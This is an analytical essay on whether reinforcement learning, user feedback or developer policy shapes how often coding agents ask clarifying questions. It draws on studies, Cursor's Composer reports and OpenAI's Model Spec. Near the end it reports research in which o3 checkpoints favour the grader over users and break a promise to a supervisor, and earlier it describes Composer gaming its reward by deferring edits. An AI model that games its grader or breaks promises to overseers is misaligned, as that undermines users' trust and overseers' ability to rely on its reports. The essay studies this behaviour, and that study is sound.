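None of these experiments shows that training made a model ask fewer questions, because nobody counted one model's questions before and after rewarding it only for finished tasks. Sun and colleagues trained a model with that reward but didn't measure how often it asked.

Several studies have trained models with a simulated user who answers their questions. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) trained agents to fetch objects for people who give ambiguous instructions. Agents trained by reinforcement learning asked more questions than agents that learned by copying examples. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions, and it got better at asking and at finishing tasks. Its improvement on one kind of task, such as database queries, also carried over to the other.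 In *SpeakRL* (2025), a model rewarded only for the quality of its questions had an 80% higher success rate than its base model.

As the arithmetic of training rewards predicts, reinforcement learning therefore doesn't discourage questions by itself. The training explanation depends on runs that reward finished work and have nobody to answer the model's questions, and none of these studies tested that setup.

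Comparing successive models doesn't support a steady decline in asking either. Under the neutral instruction in *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 asked on 56% of vague reports, compared with 19% for the older Sonnet 3.5. If each generation had received more training on finished tasks and nothing to offset it, the newer model should have asked less. But Anthropic will have changed many things between the two models, perhaps including how it rewarded questions.

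### An experiment that would separate the two causes

Researchers have varied the instruction with the model fixed, and varied training with the user's wishes fixed, but nobody seems to have varied both in one experiment. Such an experiment would need two versions of the same model, one from before reinforcement learning on agent tasks and one from after. The training would reward only finished tasks, and nobody would answer the model's questions during it. Each version would then receive the same requests, all missing a fact that only the user knows. Half the requests would invite questions, and the other half would ask the agent not to interrupt.

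The table shows what each explanation predicts for the share of requests on which the model asks. The percentages are invented.

| | The user invites questions | The user asks not to be interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60% under either explanation | 50% if training is the cause, 10% if users are |
| After reinforcement learning | 10% if training is the cause, 60% if users are | 5% if training is the cause, 10% if users are |

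If training is the cause, the asking rate should drop sharply between the two versions, even when the user invites questions. If the model is responding to users, the rate should depend on what the user says and hardly at all on the version.

A mixed result is quite possible. Reinforcement learning might leave the asking rate at 60% when the user invites questions, but cut it from 50% to 5% when the user doesn't want them. Training would then have made the model more responsive to users without removing its ability to consult them. If instead the versions from before and after training both asked on 10% of requests when told not to interrupt, and only the earlier one asked more when invited, training would have made the model ignore invitations, as Qwen 3 Coder did.

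The researchers should include a third group of requests that don't mention questions, since most real requests don't. They should also choose tasks that both versions can complete when given full instructions. Otherwise the older version might ask more only because it is worse at the tasks.

The experiment needn't take much compute with a small model. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) compares prompting, training on examples and reinforcement learning on the same open models, and counts questions separately for ambiguous and clear requests. Its reinforcement learning rewards informative questions, so it can't answer this question, but a run on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 22 hours on eight H100 chips. A small model may not behave like the ones people use at work. Developers that keep earlier versions of their large models could run the comparison on those without training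 anything new.

If both versions rarely ask questions, even when the user invites them, this stage of reinforcement learning wasn't responsible. The cause would have to be in the model's earlier training, which may include learning from people's ratings of its answers.

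## How user reactions become training rewards

Users' preferences can shape a model if its developer scores it during training by how users react to its work. Cursor has described doing this with Composer, the coding model it trains for its own product. The training changed how often Composer asked questions, but at first it made the model ask more.

### Training on live reactions

Coding models mostly practise on simulated projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this is a weakness because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore puts a version of Composer into its product, records how users respond and converts their responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, runs internal tests to check that nothing has got worse, and releases the new version. A cycle takes about five hours,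 so users can get several versions in a day.

Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. With the improved version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the starting levels, but if the change is relative and 80 of every 100 edits had stayed before, about 82 would stay afterwards.

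None of these three measures counts questions, and a model that asked more questions could do well on all three. It would make fewer edits that users later undo, and a question takes less time to write than code. A user annoyed by a question may still just answer it, and a reply like "the second one" isn't a dissatisfied message. Live reactions like these probably reveal bad guesses much better than they reveal irritation at being asked.

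### How Composer came to ask too much

Part of the reward for Cursor's Composer model depended on the edits it made. Because Composer wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants the model to clarify ambiguous requests, but Jackson and colleagues explain that a quirk in the reward kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing, and that editing would have dropped steeply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

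Cursor hasn't published the formula, but invented scores can illustrate how this could happen. Suppose the agent's best edit has a 20% chance of being wrong.

| Scoring rule | Average score for editing | Score for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct edit, 0 for a wrong one | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 for a correct edit, −1 for a wrong one | −0.2 | 0 |
| The same, with −0.3 for each question | −0.2 | −0.3 |

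The first rule resembles training on tests and teaches the agent to guess. Under the second rule, asking scores higher even if the edit has only a 1% chance of being wrong, so the agent would learn to ask about nearly everything. The third rule makes editing the better choice unless the chance of a mistake is above 30%. This is the decision rule with *c* at 0.3 and *L* at 1, except that someone at the company has to choose the value of *c*.

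Reinforcement learning is less likely to discourage an agent from asking questions if wrong guesses score worse than questions, as they could in Cursor's live training.

Jackson and colleagues report that editing fell, but not that users complained about questions. When Cursor corrected the reward, it seems to have judged that people who open a coding agent want more edits than Composer was about to make. That judgement is reasonable, but it overrode a reward Cursor had built from users' own behaviour. If the questions had annoyed many people in ways the signals could detect, the reward should have discouraged Composer from asking them without anyone stepping in. Either most users didn't mind, or they showed their annoyance in ways Cursor wasn't measuring, for example by closing the window.

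Someone who sent Composer the same requests before and after the fix would presumably attribute the drop in questions to training, but Cursor changed the training because of what it thought users wanted. Developers rarely publish accounts like this one, and even Cursor doesn't report how often Composer asked questions at any stage, so the sizes of the rise and the fall are unknown.

### Rewards that developers add by hand

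Cursor's simulated training also contains judgements about users. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes rewards for communication and coding style, in addition to the reward for good code. Cursor's researchers add more rewards during a run when they see a habit they dislike. For instance, the model once started leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments.

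One of these additions penalises effort, to make the model quick on easy requests while letting it think longer on hard ones. The penalty is

C(*x*) = [(1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1] / [*k*(1 − *q*)],

where *x* combines the amount of text, the number of tool calls and the number of turns, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 2, it simplifies to *x*/(1 + *x*). Raising *x* from 1 to 2 then increases the penalty from 0.50 to 0.67, while raising it from 9 to 10 increases it only from 0.90 to 0.91.

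If somebody answered the agent's question and the work continued, the extra turn would increase the effort penalty a lot on a small job and very little on a large one, which might be roughly what many users want. Cursor presents the penalty as a way to save time, though, so any effect on questions could be accidental. If nobody answered, a question would end the attempt early and keep the effort penalty low, but the agent would lose the reward for finished code.

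Cursor also tests for some of the resulting problems. One test measures how the model handles ambiguous prompts, and another checks whether it edits code when the user only asked a question. The requests in Cursor's main benchmark come from its own engineers' sessions and have a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it examined. A developer that tests on short, vague requests has a better chance of noticing that its agent guesses badly.

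### Why a rater who sees one reply prefers a guess

Developers were training chat models on people's reactions well before Cursor's experiment. In the standard method, raters read a conversation and rank several next replies, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they rank highly. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that this was why models answered ambiguous requests without asking what the user meant. In one of their examples, two leading models answered a question about "football" by assuming one meaning of the word.

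Suppose ten raters each imagine asking who won last year's football final. Six mean American football and four mean soccer. One reply names the Super Bowl winner, and the other asks which sport they mean. The six who mean American football choose the first reply because it gives them a complete, correct answer, while the other four choose the second. Since most raters prefer the guess, the model learns to guess instead of asking.

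The question should win if each rater instead answers it and sees the model's next response before choosing. All ten raters then get the right answer, while the guess satisfies only six.

The raters in the first version preferred the guess because the benefit of asking would have come in a reply they never saw. They never had to answer the question, so it took almost none of their time and impatience doesn't explain their preference. Ratings collected this way can make users seem to dislike questions. The bias may be even stronger with raters who didn't write the request, since a confident answer based on any sensible reading of it will look right to them.

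Zhang and colleagues tried the second approach with simulated users. They ranked each reply by the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted, and ranked the direct answer higher in a tie so that a clarifying question that helped nobody would not be rewarded. They trained three small models on factual questions, many of them ambiguous. After learning from examples, the version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering asked for clarification on about 12% of the test questions. After training on the new rankings, it did so on about 56%, and its score for matching users' intended answers rose from 21.3 to 24.3 out of 100.

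This is a clear example of preference training making a model ask more questions, but the model didn't get much better at choosing when to ask. Its decisions matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. Apart from the tie-break, the method doesn't penalize asking, so a model trained this way could easily ask more than real users would like.

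### What preference data contain

Zhang and colleagues offered their account of raters as speculation. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, had already found some support for it in UltraFeedback, a public collection of preferred and rejected replies. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. But a language model supplied the preferences, so they are evidence of how a model judges single replies, and only indirectly of what people want. The count also included every kind of question, not just clarifying ones.

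Shaikh and colleagues trained a version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback to see how such data affect a model, then had it write the supporter's replies in emotional-support conversations. Follow-up questions, which ask the other person to say more, fell from 20.0% of its replies to 16.0%. As training continued, the model's choices about when to ask or acknowledge something also matched those of human supporters less and less.

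There is little direct evidence that this training removes clarifying questions. The model asked them in about 0.5% of replies before the training and 0.9% after, a difference well within the margin of error. The human supporters asked them in only 3% of replies. Llama models trained on human preferences also asked fewer questions and gave fewer acknowledgments, by an average of 7% or 12% depending on the training method, but these figures again combine clarifying questions with other ways of building understanding. Preference training on single replies still seems to make models less inclined to check that they have understood.

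Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, took the remedy further by rewarding each reply for how the rest of the conversation might go. A simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply earns the average score of the possible continuations. The score is

task success − min(*λ* × length, 1) + a model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

Here *λ* sets the weight of the penalty for conversation length. Like Cursor's effort penalty, *λ* is a researcher's estimate of the user's patience.

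A small model trained this way passed the tests on 13.0% of coding problems, up from 9.3%. In a separate trial with 201 paid participants who wrote documents with an AI assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with conventionally trained models, and the work took 10.4% less time. The participants were at their screens and had a document to finish, so answering the assistant's questions could help them straight away. The trial doesn't show how people would feel about coming back to find the assistant waiting for an answer. CollabLLM's reward also directly includes engagement, and the paper measures interactivity in general instead of counting clarifying questions.

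All these experiments used small chat models. A coding agent may get much more of its reward from tests, and it's unclear how much of a habit learned from ratings of chat replies would remain after that later training.

### What developers say they want

Developers' published policies mostly favour asking the user. Anthropic encourages other developers to train their models to ask about ambiguous tasks, as it does with Claude. It argues on safety grounds that a model which recognises and acts on its own uncertainty complements outside safeguards such as permission systems. This argument would still apply if users disliked the questions, so a developer can also reward questions that users don't want.

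OpenAI's position has a longer public record. The first version of its Model Spec, in 2024, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the model's default behaviours (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). The 2025 wording told models to state their assumptions and to ask "when appropriate" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). In the October 2025 version's example of what can go wrong, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid this, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants.

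The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent. A model could follow that principle by asking a question or by making a well-informed guess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, so there is little reason to think OpenAI has begun to discourage models from asking questions.

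Words like "necessary" and "appropriate" in OpenAI's Model Spec don't set a rate. A model that asked clarifying questions on 5% of vague tasks and one that asked on 50% could both comply, depending on how "appropriate" is interpreted. The Model Spec also describes intended behavior rather than measured behavior. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

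The prompting guides often give the opposite instruction, as does OpenAI's standard Codex prompt. The two are compatible if the policy describes a default and the prompt adapts it for people who want uninterrupted work. But an agent given such a prompt may still rarely ask, even though its developer trained it to.

These prompts are also indirect evidence about training. Developers have little reason to tell a model not to ask questions if training has already stopped it from asking. The lines in OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides suggest that at least some of their models still asked more than the developers wanted in certain products. Such instructions may then affect later training. Cursor trains Composer 2 inside a close copy of its product, with a system message in the prompt. If a developer's system message discouraged questions and training rewarded the model for following it, the model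 could learn from the developer's assumptions about users even if no user had complained.

### Models that serve the grader instead of the user

Users' wishes might also fail to shape a model's behaviour because the model learns to pursue the score itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, about what different parties prefer. In one copy's documents, the automated grader gave higher scores to one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy writes in the style that its grader supposedly scores higher, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

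The researchers applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, the results changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the later versions were just better at absorbing whatever the documents contained.

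The same trend appeared when the choice mattered more. In one test, the agent has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but can finish the job only by using it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

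An agent like the late version might guess even when its user is clearly waiting to help, because it expects the grader to reward a finished job. The same agent could ask pointless questions if it expected the grader to look for questions. A low asking rate would therefore be poor evidence of what users want, and a high one might be no better. Similarly, Composer's extra questions protected its score whether or not it needed to ask the user.

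Højmark and colleagues didn't test clarifying questions, though, and the versions of o3 they used lacked the safety training that a released model gets. The trend was also weaker and less consistent on two of the four main coding tests. They also checked the method on a model deliberately trained to please users, and that model appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to the model's training rather than the method, partly because the model they started from already favoured the grader.

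Models also differ a great deal. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only 2 points for Kimi K2.5, which Cursor used as the starting point for Composer 2. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model could also behave differently across settings, in ordinary chat going by what seems to satisfy the user, but reasoning about graders on tasks that resemble its training.

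Live training brings grading closer to users because the scores come from what users do. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition. Composer's questions showed how important that condition is. The reward also depends on which users react. Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, often from people who are still working on the code and could answer a question quickly. Cursor expects agents to work increasingly in the background, with users returning every few hours to judge a complete result. Those users could react badly if a job stopped to ask a question or if it finished based on a wrong guess, so training on their reactions could make agents ask more or less often.
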